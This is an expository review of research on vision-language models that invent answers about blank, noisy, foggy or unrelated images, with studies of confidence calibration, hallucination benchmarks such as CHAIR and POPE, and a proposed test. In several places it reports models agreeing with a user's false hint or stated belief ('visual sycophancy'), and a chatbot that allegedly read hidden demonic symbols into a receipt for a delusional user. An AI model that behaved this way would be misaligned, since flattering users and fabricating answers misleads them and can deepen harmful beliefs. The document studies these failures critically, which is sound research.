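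In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions about real photographs, then repeated the questions with each photograph replaced by a black image, random noise or an unrelated photograph. The table shows results for five of the models. The first two columns give the share of questions for which the model invented an answer, and the last gives the share for which it reported an object that was mentioned in the question but absent from the unrelated photograph.

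| Model | Black image | Noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 0.3% | 14% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14% | 18% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46% | 68% | 15% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91% | 52% | 54% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99% | 79% | 37% |

These models were about equally accurate on the real photographs, at 67 to 76 per cent, so ordinary accuracy does little to predict how a model handles an empty image. Qwen3-VL's results also show that a model can avoid inventing answers, at least for black images and noise.

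Hong and Quan wanted to know whether a model that invents an answer has detected that the image is black. They replaced the photograph with a black image and calculated how much more probable this made each of several statements, such as "The image is completely black." If at least one became about 4.5 times as probable per token, they counted the black image as detected. They then measured how much the black image changed the probabilities of the model's answer, and checked whether the model refused to answer.

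In 48 per cent of the 9,000 cases, the black image registered, changed the answer's probabilities and led to a refusal. In 28 per cent, it registered and changed the probabilities, but the model still invented an answer. Hong and Quan call this "visual sycophancy", although no user was pressing the model for an answer. Earlier versions of the paper gave a much higher figure for this group because they counted many refusals as invented answers. In another 19 per cent, the image registered but barely changed the probabilities, and in the remaining 6 per cent it did not register.

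Two human readers checked 25 answers in the "visual sycophancy" group and found that 20 gave the user no sign that anything was wrong with the image. The models' internal activity also distinguished black images from photographs almost perfectly, but this is an easy distinction, and the result does not show that the models use it when answering.

Larger models of the same generation did not consistently invent answers more often, although Hong and Quan write that they do. For black images, the rate rose with model size from 46 to 76 per cent in Llama 3.2 but fell from 46 to 40 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL. Only the "visual sycophancy" share rose in both families, and in Qwen2.5-VL it rose because fewer cases fell into the group where the image had little effect.

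### When the user supplies the answer

Users can also state outright what they think a picture shows. *PENDULUM* (2025) gives an example in which two models correctly counted three football players in a photograph. When the question included a hint that there were two, both answered "two". *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier benchmark, MM-SY, in which models often followed the user instead of the image, especially when the user sounded certain.

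Watanabe's experiment suggests that the influence of a user's claim depends partly on the image, and may be greatest when nothing in the picture contradicts it. In one condition, the prompt falsely stated that one line was slightly longer and then asked which line looked longer. In the control drawings, which contained no illusion, Sonnet 5.5 named that line in 84 per cent of the answers that chose a side. In the illusion drawings, where the statement contradicted the illusion, the answers mostly followed the illusion.

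Asking a chatbot to find a hidden meaning in a picture is a suggestion of this kind. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who had killed his mother and himself earlier that month. Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. According to the newspaper, he asked the chatbot to look for hidden messages in a Chinese restaurant receipt, and it told him the receipt contained symbols representing his mother and a demon.

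In December 2025, the estate of Soelberg's mother sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and contributed to her death. The posted conversations are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but its role in the killing is the estate's allegation. In the exchange about the receipt, the model could have read every dish and price correctly and still supplied a hidden meaning because Soelberg had asked for one.

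## Whether confidence falls as the evidence does

A wrong answer does less harm if the model's confidence is low, because a program can then pass the case to a person. Researchers have tested whether confidence falls along with accuracy by degrading photographs in steps and measuring both.

### How each measure can fail

Suppose a user shows a model the duck-rabbit drawing and asks which animal it is. A good measure of confidence would reflect both readings of the drawing, but internal confidence may not. If the language prior or the question favours "duck", the model may give that word a probability of 95 per cent, although "rabbit" is just as defensible. Internal confidence can also be misleadingly low if the model divides its probability between "duck", "a duck" and "a drawing of a duck", which all mean the same thing.

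Verbalized confidence can be unreliable, since a model may write "90 per cent" only because such figures are common. Agreement between repeated samples adds little to what the model's internal confidence already shows. If the model gives "duck" a probability of 95 per cent, ten random samples will all be "duck" about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10).

Researchers check these measures in two ways. To test calibration, they sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

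ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the earlier example, which stated 90 per cent confidence for every answer and was right 90 per cent of the time, has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

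### Verbalized confidence on damaged photographs

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They asked 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 that involved counting, each about a different photograph. They then added noise, blur or JPEG compression to the photographs at five strengths and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

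On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage to the images increased, while the confidence the models stated stayed about the same. The gap between accuracy and confidence widened more clearly on the hard questions. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear. After the researchers added noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep. It stated 95 per cent confidence both times. For the counting questions, the models had to give a range that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it, even when the photographs were undamaged.

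The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly damaged images. The researchers left these refusals out of the accuracy and confidence figures, which can make a model that often refuses look more accurate and better calibrated. The models were less likely to notice noise than heavy blur, and sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, whose small dots of colour resemble noise.

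A model's stated confidence may stay flat partly because it depends little on what the model has just written about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning. In about 64 to 73 per cent of cases, this barely changed the model's stated confidence in its reading of the image. In a version trained to be better calibrated, the share was 70 to 79 per cent.

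### Verbalized and internal confidence compared

Borszukovszki and colleagues could not measure internal confidence because the companies did not provide token probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared internal and stated confidence in two open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the images, each at three strengths, which brought the total to 3,800 answers across both models.

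Qwen2-VL's verbalized confidence averaged between 87 and 90 per cent in every condition. The prompt contained a sample answer with a confidence of 85, which may have led the model to give similar figures. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of 15 trial attempts. The table shows how well each measure separated Qwen2-VL's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Photographs | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, internal |
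|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result for undamaged photographs is based on only one wrong answer. The next three rows are better evidence that internal confidence was more useful, though each has only 7 to 13 errors. In severe low light, accuracy was 22 per cent, about what guessing would give. If most of the correct answers there were lucky guesses, no confidence measure could have separated them from the wrong ones. Both measures should still have fallen sharply, but they stayed high, with verbalized confidence falling by only 3 percentage points and internal confidence by 6.

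Ferdous also tried to correct the verbalized confidences with temperature scaling, which adjusts them all by the same rule. On undamaged photographs, Qwen2-VL stated about 90 per cent confidence but was right 99 per cent of the time, so the best rule was to square the odds, which turns 90 per cent (9 to 1) into 98.8 per cent (81 to 1). In severe low light, this rule based on clear images made calibration worse, raising a confidence of 87 per cent to about 98 and the calibration error from 0.65 to 0.76.

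A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), compared the 2-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, both compressed to save memory. Internal confidence had an average AUROC of 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, while verbalized confidence had averages of 0.61 and 0.69. Ferdous then set a confidence threshold for each model that 90 per cent of its answers about undamaged photographs would pass. In severe low light, only 39 per cent of the larger model's answers passed, and all of those were correct. This shows that internal confidence can fall when an image becomes unclear. Under strong glare, however, 65 per cent of the smaller model's answers passed, and nearly a fifth of those were wrong.

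The follow-up also casts some doubt on the earlier collapse in accuracy in low light. The uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model got 60 per cent right under the same settings, compared with 22 per cent in the first study. This may be because the follow-up accepted replies that gave only the name of the dish, without the requested format. If the first study did not count some of these replies, it underestimated the model's accuracy.

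### Fog and water

In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya, in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured damage in metres of visibility instead of arbitrary strengths. They added artificial fog to 1,000 outdoor scenes using a standard formula:

colour in fog = t × original colour + (1 − t) × colour of the fog, where t = e^(−βz)

Here z is the distance to the object, which another network estimated from the photograph, and β is the density of the fog. Visibility V is the distance at which a black object keeps 2 per cent of its contrast, so e^(−βV) = 0.02 and V = 3.912/β. An object 5 metres away keeps 73 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 62.5 metres and 20 per cent when it is 12.1 metres. When visibility is 1.95 metres, the same object keeps about 0.004 per cent, which is far too little for an ordinary image file to record.

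The researchers tested eight levels of visibility, halving the distance each time from 250 metres down to 1.95 metres. They drew a red box around one object after adding the fog, so the box stayed visible, and asked the model to identify the object from four options. They chose the wrong answers so that guessing common objects would help little. They tested five models with 2 to 5 billion parameters, but used only 600 of the scenes for Gemma-4-E2B and 400 for Qwen3-VL-4B. As a control, they replaced the scene with plain grey and kept the box.

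Accuracy stayed high until visibility was well below 60 metres, then fell quickly. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 97 per cent of the time at 62.5 metres, 74 per cent at 15.6, 38 per cent at 7.8 and 25 per cent at 3.9. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the result for fog with 1.95 metres of visibility, then for the blank image.

| Model | Accuracy, clear scene | Accuracy, fog / blank | Internal confidence, fog / blank | Verbalized confidence, fog / blank |
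|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% / 26% | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% / 30% | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.65 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% / 24% | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% / 28% | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% / 25% | 0.38 / 0.38 | none given |

In the thickest fog, all five models performed at about chance level, but four of them still had an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.84. The fifth, SmolVLM2, had an internal confidence that fell much closer to its accuracy. But on clear scenes its confidence was too low, averaging 0.70 when the model was right 85 per cent of the time.

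The results for fogged and blank images are almost identical, so the fog removed nearly all the useful evidence. The remaining confidence must come mostly from the question, the options and the models' tendencies.

Fauzan and Surya summarise the delay between the fall in accuracy and the fall in confidence as the blind-spot width:

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clear scenes to chance. For Qwen3-VL-4B, halfway between 99 and 25 per cent is 62 per cent. The model scored 74 per cent at 15.6 metres and 41 per cent at 7.8, which puts the halfway point at about 12.1 metres. V_aware is the corresponding point for confidence, halfway between 1.00 and 0.25, or about 0.63. The model's internal confidence never fell that far, so the researchers used the lowest visibility they had tested, 1.95 metres:

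W ≥ log₁₀(12.1 / 1.95) = log₁₀(6.2) ≈ 0.79

If confidence reaches its halfway point at all, visibility there is at least 6.2 times lower than where accuracy reached its own. An error that scaled all the estimated distances by the same factor would not affect W, because both visibilities would change equally. The minimum width of 0.79 mainly reflects where the test stopped. Even thicker fog would probably not have brought confidence down to 0.63, since it was still 0.84 on the blank image. For the same reason, the slightly larger minimum widths of the other confident models, 0.80 to 0.86, don't mean that their blind spots are worse.

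Internal confidence was still useful in light fog. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 metres of visibility and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, but it fell to 0.53 at 1.95 metres, where correct answers were mostly luck. At 15.6 metres or less, three of the models were right only 45 to 50 per cent of the time when their internal confidence was at least 0.9.

Asking for caution did not reliably lower verbalized confidence. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its average confidence in the thickest fog was 0.96, up from 0.90 with the original wording. Yet in thick fog most of the models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" when given the option, so their answers could still reflect the lack of evidence.

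The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a car. In the thickest fog, the four confident models answered "no" almost every time, with internal confidence of 0.92 or more. That answer is wrong when the hidden object is a car, but it is reasonable if the box looks empty. High confidence is harder to justify when a model picks "car" from a list of four objects.

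An underwater version, in which red light faded fastest, gave similar results. At 1.95 metres, the same four models had an average internal confidence of 0.68 to 0.82. The water was free of particles, so the test is weak evidence about muddy water. The fog was artificial too, and no people took the test for comparison.

The results also suggest that studies can miss the problem if they don't degrade the images enough. The five strengths of fog in ImageNet-C, a common test of image classifiers, corresponded to typical visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. All five models kept nearly their normal accuracy at those visibilities.

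### Confidence in a single image

In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) used a grey rectangle to cover, in four steps, the object that each question was about. Over 176 questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 64 to 36 per cent, and its typical token probability fell from about 73 to 57 per cent. Covering an equally large area elsewhere reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. An average can fall smoothly even if confidence on individual images rises and falls between steps.

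Although confidence fell on average, it rose at 44 per cent of the steps, and at least once for 92 per cent of the questions. The second figure is close to what the first would produce, since four steps with a 44 per cent chance of a rise at each would include at least one rise about 90 per cent of the time. Many of the rises may also be tiny. When Muhamath covered the irrelevant areas, confidence barely changed overall but still rose at 53 per cent of steps. A small change in confidence on one image is therefore hard to interpret.

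### Blank images as a comparison

A model's high internal confidence can come from its language prior, and the confidence score doesn't show when this has happened. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked at the fifth of answers that depended least on the image and found some that were wrong despite above-average token probabilities. *VL-Calibration* (2026) attributes most of the high-confidence wrong answers it examined to details that the model misperceived or that did not exist.

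Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, used blank images to train a better measure. They recorded a model's internal state for each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. They then trained a probe to predict from this state whether the answer would be correct. For each correct answer, training also added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, γ − (confidence with real image − confidence with black image))

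If the required gap γ is 0.2 and the two confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty teaches the probe to give lower confidence when the image is black. After training, the probe needs only the real image. Its average AUROC across five models was 0.79 and its average ECE was 0.07, both better than the seven alternatives.

However, the penalty applies to every correct answer, including those the model could have given without the image, such as "yellow" for the color of a banana. The probe therefore doesn't directly measure whether the model used the image, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues present it only as a way to predict whether an answer is correct.

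### Semantic entropy and small changes to the image

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If every answer means "duck", H is 0. Grouping solves the problem of different wordings, but Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, argue that the measure can still miss visual ambiguity. Every sample starts from the same image vectors, and only the choice of words is random. If the vectors strongly favour one reading, so that "duck" has a probability of 99 per cent, ten samples will all say "duck" about 90 per cent of the time.

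To test this, the researchers took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly, converted its final-layer image vectors into probabilities over words, and measured their spread. When the spread was narrow, repeated samples mostly agreed on the wrong answer. Adding slight noise to the image made the answers more varied. But the questions came from VILP, a test in which the text suggests an answer that the image contradicts, so the model's reliance on the text could also explain why it kept repeating the same mistake.

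Some other methods rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes. Ta and colleagues combined several wordings with several slightly noisy copies of each image and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54 per cent of the answers in a group came from a single wording, compared with 39 per cent from a single copy of the image. Three other models showed the same tendency. The researchers conclude that rephrasing mostly measures sensitivity to wording. This concern is fair, but sensitivity to wording can be related to how ambiguous the image is. In the duck-rabbit experiments by Takatsuki and colleagues, hints in the question changed the answer when the drawing was ambiguous, but almost never when it clearly showed a duck.

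Visual Semantic Entropy keeps the question fixed and changes only the image:

1. Record the model's most probable answer to the original image.
2. Make ten copies of the image, each with slight random noise.
3. Ask the same question about each copy and sample one answer.
4. Group the answers by meaning, and pick the answer in each group that is closest to the others.
5. Calculate the average distance in meaning between the groups, giving more weight to larger ones.

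The last step uses the formula

uncertainty = 2 × sum over pairs of groups of (share of first group × share of second group × distance between them)

Suppose the ten answers to a duck-rabbit drawing are six "duck", three "rabbit" and one "bird". On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance in meaning is 0.9 between duck and rabbit, 0.2 between duck and bird, and 0.8 between rabbit and bird. The uncertainty is then

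2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.40

If all ten answers were "duck", the new measure would be 0. Ordinary semantic entropy would be 0.90 for the mixed answers and would stay the same if "bird" were replaced with "bicycle". But the new measure would rise to about 0.50, assuming a distance of 1 between a bicycle and either animal.

The next table gives the AUROC of four measures. The questions in A-OKVQA are about ordinary photographs and require general knowledge to answer. VILP and VLMs Are Biased contain pictures that contradict what a model would predict.

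| Test and model | Verbalized | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| A-OKVQA, Gemma 3 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| VILP, Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

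The new measure scored best in every row of the results table, though its lead was sometimes small. For Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, most of the gain came from adding the noise, which raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.70 to 0.76. The new formula raised it further to 0.78.

Token entropy, an internal measure of confidence based on how spread out the token probabilities are, often did no better than verbalized confidence here. This differs from Ferdous's results, perhaps because Ferdous's models chose from four dishes, while these models wrote their own answers and could word them in many ways.

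It is less clear that Visual Semantic Entropy measures ambiguity in particular. Its AUROC was 0.79 when Ta and colleagues added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and still 0.75 when they added noise everywhere else instead. AUROC also measures how well a score predicts errors, but a picture can be ambiguous without making any answer wrong, as with the famous drawing that can correctly be called a duck or a rabbit.

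### What degraded images can show about random ones

A photograph of a bus in thick fog has a right answer even if nobody can see the bus, so researchers can calculate accuracy, and a lucky guess counts as correct. White noise contains no object, so every object a model names is wrong, and AUROC is undefined unless some answers say that there is no object.

Experiments with degraded images can show that a model's confidence doesn't depend on having evidence. In the most direct example, the blank control in the fog study, four models strongly favoured one option when the picture contained only a red box. However, the question "What is the object inside the red box?" implies that there is an object, so the result doesn't show how often these models would name one if simply asked to describe a grey image.

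*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing random images. The researchers asked four models to classify mammograms, then replaced each mammogram with an unrelated photograph, a blank image or nothing. No medical category was correct for these inputs, so they added the option "none of the above". MedGemma-4B never chose it when asked for the standard cancer-screening category, and its confidence in its choice was about 95 out of 100. InternVL3-8B chose "none of the above" 91 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for real mammograms.

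Nam and colleagues write that confidence in the chosen answers stayed near 90 to 100, with an exception for InternVL3. When there was no image, it often chose "none of the above", which was the right response, but gave that answer a confidence of about 0. A confidence score therefore doesn't reliably show whether an answer is right.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5, on conflicting evidence. It started with a video, a sound and a text that matched, then replaced all three with unrelated content. Average confidence remained between about 60 and 100 per cent. This result can't be applied directly to noise, because the inputs contained plenty of information that pointed to different answers.

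Degraded photographs also can't show which patterns a model will report in random images. A blurred bus may keep its colour and outline, which can lead the model to a related answer such as "truck". Static or an inkblot can resemble something by chance, and the encoder may add patterns that aren't in the image.

Methods that work on degraded photographs may fail on random images. Adding slight noise to a photograph can bring out a second reading, but static looks much the same after noise is added. If the language prior leads the model to answer "a person" for all ten noisy copies of the static, Visual Semantic Entropy will be 0, the same as for a clear photograph of a person.

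## Why standard benchmarks miss the problem and what a better test needs

A model can do well on the usual hallucination tests and still describe objects in a blank picture. Most of these tests use clear photographs, and models can answer many questions about a photograph without being given the image.

### How CHAIR and POPE work

CHAIR measures how often captions mention objects that aren't there. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed it for MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program searches each caption for these objects, including synonyms such as "player" for a person, and compares them with the labels and with captions written by people. The measure has two versions:

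CHAIRᵢ = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object / all captions

In one example, a model described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects it mentioned was not in the image, so the caption's CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. CHAIR counts only the 80 listed objects, so a model's score would not change if it reported a ghost in a curtain.

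The result also depends on how much the model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second prompt produced captions about 40 per cent longer, and the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 33 to 63 per cent.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They wrote six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. POPE has three versions. One uses absent objects picked at random, another uses the most common objects in the collection, and the third uses the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The third version is usually the hardest.

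The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On POPE, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, so its F1 is 66.7 per cent. Several early models came close to this, including LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 95 to 99 per cent of the questions. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 per cent with four wordings of the questions, and Li and colleagues use this to argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. This is weak evidence, because a model that says "yes" to almost everything will score about 67 per cent with any wording.

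### Why ordinary photographs hide false alarms

Newer models rarely make such mistakes on POPE. In *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), the model Ovis2-8B reported only 22 of 1,500 randomly chosen absent objects as present. However, a sharp photograph of a kitchen contains plenty of evidence that there is no zebra in it, so the low rate doesn't show how the model would answer if the picture contained little evidence either way.

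Label errors also hid some false alarms. Neuhaus and Hein checked all 500 photographs and found that 9.3 per cent of POPE's "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. For "no" labels, the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 per cent. Many of the wrong "yes" labels were for look-alikes, such as parsley labelled as broccoli or a kite carried over someone's shoulder labelled as an umbrella. A model that made the same mistake was marked correct. With corrected labels, most models had almost twice as many false alarms in the random version. InternVL2.5-26B, which had the highest average F1 with the old labels, fell to tenth of 17.

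Wrong labels can also make a good system look worse than it is. *SpecLook* (2026) reports 234 answers that were wrong according to POPE's labels. Under corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were clear errors.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how much POPE scores depend on the details of an image. On 300 POPE questions, they randomly removed three quarters of the image vectors before these reached the language model, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 fell by only about 3 per cent. But the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining vectors could still reflect the missing parts. When they blacked out three quarters of the picture itself, both models' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

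They also used an image editor to replace the object in the question with something unrelated. After checking the results by hand, they had 117 edited pictures, and the correct answer for each was "no". In another test, they added "unknown" as a possible answer and showed the models black pictures, as well as photographs mixed with 75 per cent noise.

| Model | "Yes" to absent objects in ordinary photographs | "Yes" after replacement | "Unknown" for black pictures | "Unknown" for heavy noise |
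|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 50% | 0% | 78% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 37% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 35% | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1% | 27% | 0% | 3% |

The object is absent in the first two columns, but false alarms are far more common in the second. After the edit, the rest of the scene still suggests the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. Some "yes" answers may be due to imperfect edits, since the researchers didn't ask people the same questions.

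Lan and colleagues also blacked out only the object's own pixels, and seven models still answered "yes" 67 to 94 per cent of the time. This result is less worrying because the outline remained, and a dog-shaped silhouette is some evidence of a dog.

The "unknown" results also need careful interpretation. Some models can't run without an image, so Lan and colleagues used a black picture for the "no image" condition. Except for Gemma, the models almost never answered "yes" to questions about it. Their accuracy was about 50 per cent because the labels still referred to the original photographs. But "no" is a correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the picture is black, so there was little reason to choose "unknown". Gemma was clearly wrong when it answered "yes" to 36 per cent of the questions about black pictures.

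Heavy noise left parts of the photograph faintly present, and most models rarely chose "unknown". Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80 per cent of the time, but when Gemma did answer, its answer was always "yes", whether or not the object was in the picture.

Yes-or-no questions can also miss errors that appear in descriptions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to every question about black pictures, but when Lan and colleagues asked for descriptions, 95.5 per cent mentioned an object that wasn't there, according to the scoring program of another benchmark, AMBER. The figure was 64 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, 5 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B and zero for InternVL3. Lan and colleagues warn that the program may have scored some unusual replies wrongly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

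### High scores without the images

Many newer benchmarks have harder questions about scans, diagrams or videos, but models can often answer these without the images too. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on six such benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical ones generally highest.

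These figures include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9 per cent of the questions correctly without images and 65.5 per cent with them, which gives a mirage score of 67 per cent. But the questions have five options, so random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both accuracies:

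corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

For GPT-5.1, this is 23.9 / 45.5, or about 52 per cent. The correction can make a large difference. Ye and colleagues tested a small model that scored 83 and 85 per cent on two benchmarks before the correction, and 27 and 66 per cent after it.

Asadi and colleagues also showed how much a model can learn from the wording of a benchmark's questions. They took a language model with 3 billion parameters that couldn't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The comparison with radiologists was uneven, because the model had trained on questions from the same source. But if a model can do this well without seeing the X-rays,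 the test is a poor measure of how well anyone reads them.

To find questions that models can answer from the text alone, benchmark designers sometimes tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess, so this check probably misses some of those questions.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 nano gave no usable answer to 67.5 per cent of questions without images and 10.3 per cent with them. A model that refuses to guess will appear to depend more on the image than one that guesses freely.

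### What B-Clean removes and what it leaves

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to remove questions that models can answer without the image:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and the benchmark's training set, and remove any further questions it can answer.
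4. Test the models with images on the remaining questions.

They used this method, without the optional step, to compare GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

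The ranking of the three models changed on two of the benchmarks. But B-Clean also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the method would discard about half the questions in a good test.

The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because every model got them wrong without the image. They include questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer and questions with a wrong label. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4 per cent on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options.

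Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the cleaned benchmark can only be used to compare the models that were used to clean it. They also warn that public questions tend to end up in the training data of later models. Even a perfectly cleaned benchmark would have a correct answer to every question, so it would not show how a model responds when an image doesn't support a single answer.

Degtiarev and colleagues made a more careful comparison by testing three models on MMStar, a benchmark meant to include only questions that require the image. For 20.2 per cent of the questions, average accuracy was the same with and without images. To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, they shuffled the no-image results among the questions and still found equal accuracy for 17.0 per cent. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is the only evidence here that something about the questions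 made the image unnecessary.

Questions can be much harder to guess if the model has to write its own answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues tested whether models could draw everyday conclusions from pictures and videos. GPT-6 Astra got 53.6 per cent right when it was given the pictures and videos and 6.6 per cent without them, while people got 93.1 per cent right. But the researchers kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks, partly because they rejected uninformative pictures and any question on which the reviewers disagreed. This filtering makes the scoring more reliable but excludes the images most likely to produce unsupported readings.

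### A proposed test

Nobody appears to have published a test that combines clear, ambiguous and structureless images with matched controls, human answers and a score for fit. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Use a program to create 300 new scenes, each with one known object. Mix each scene with more and more noise, so that it has a clear version, three degraded versions and one of pure noise.
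2. Make a twin of each clear and degraded picture without the object, keeping everything else the same.
3. Add 300 random inkblots and 300 plain patches of different colours.
4. Ask the model to describe each image. In a separate conversation, ask it to choose from a list that includes "no recognisable object" and "impossible to tell". Use three wordings for each kind of question.
5. Repeat a tenth of the questions four more times, and ask every question once without an image.
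6. Show the images to people and give them the same instructions.
7. Ask judges who don't know whether an answer came from a person or a model to decide whether it claims a resemblance or the presence of an object. For the inkblots, they also rate how well the answer fits the blot.

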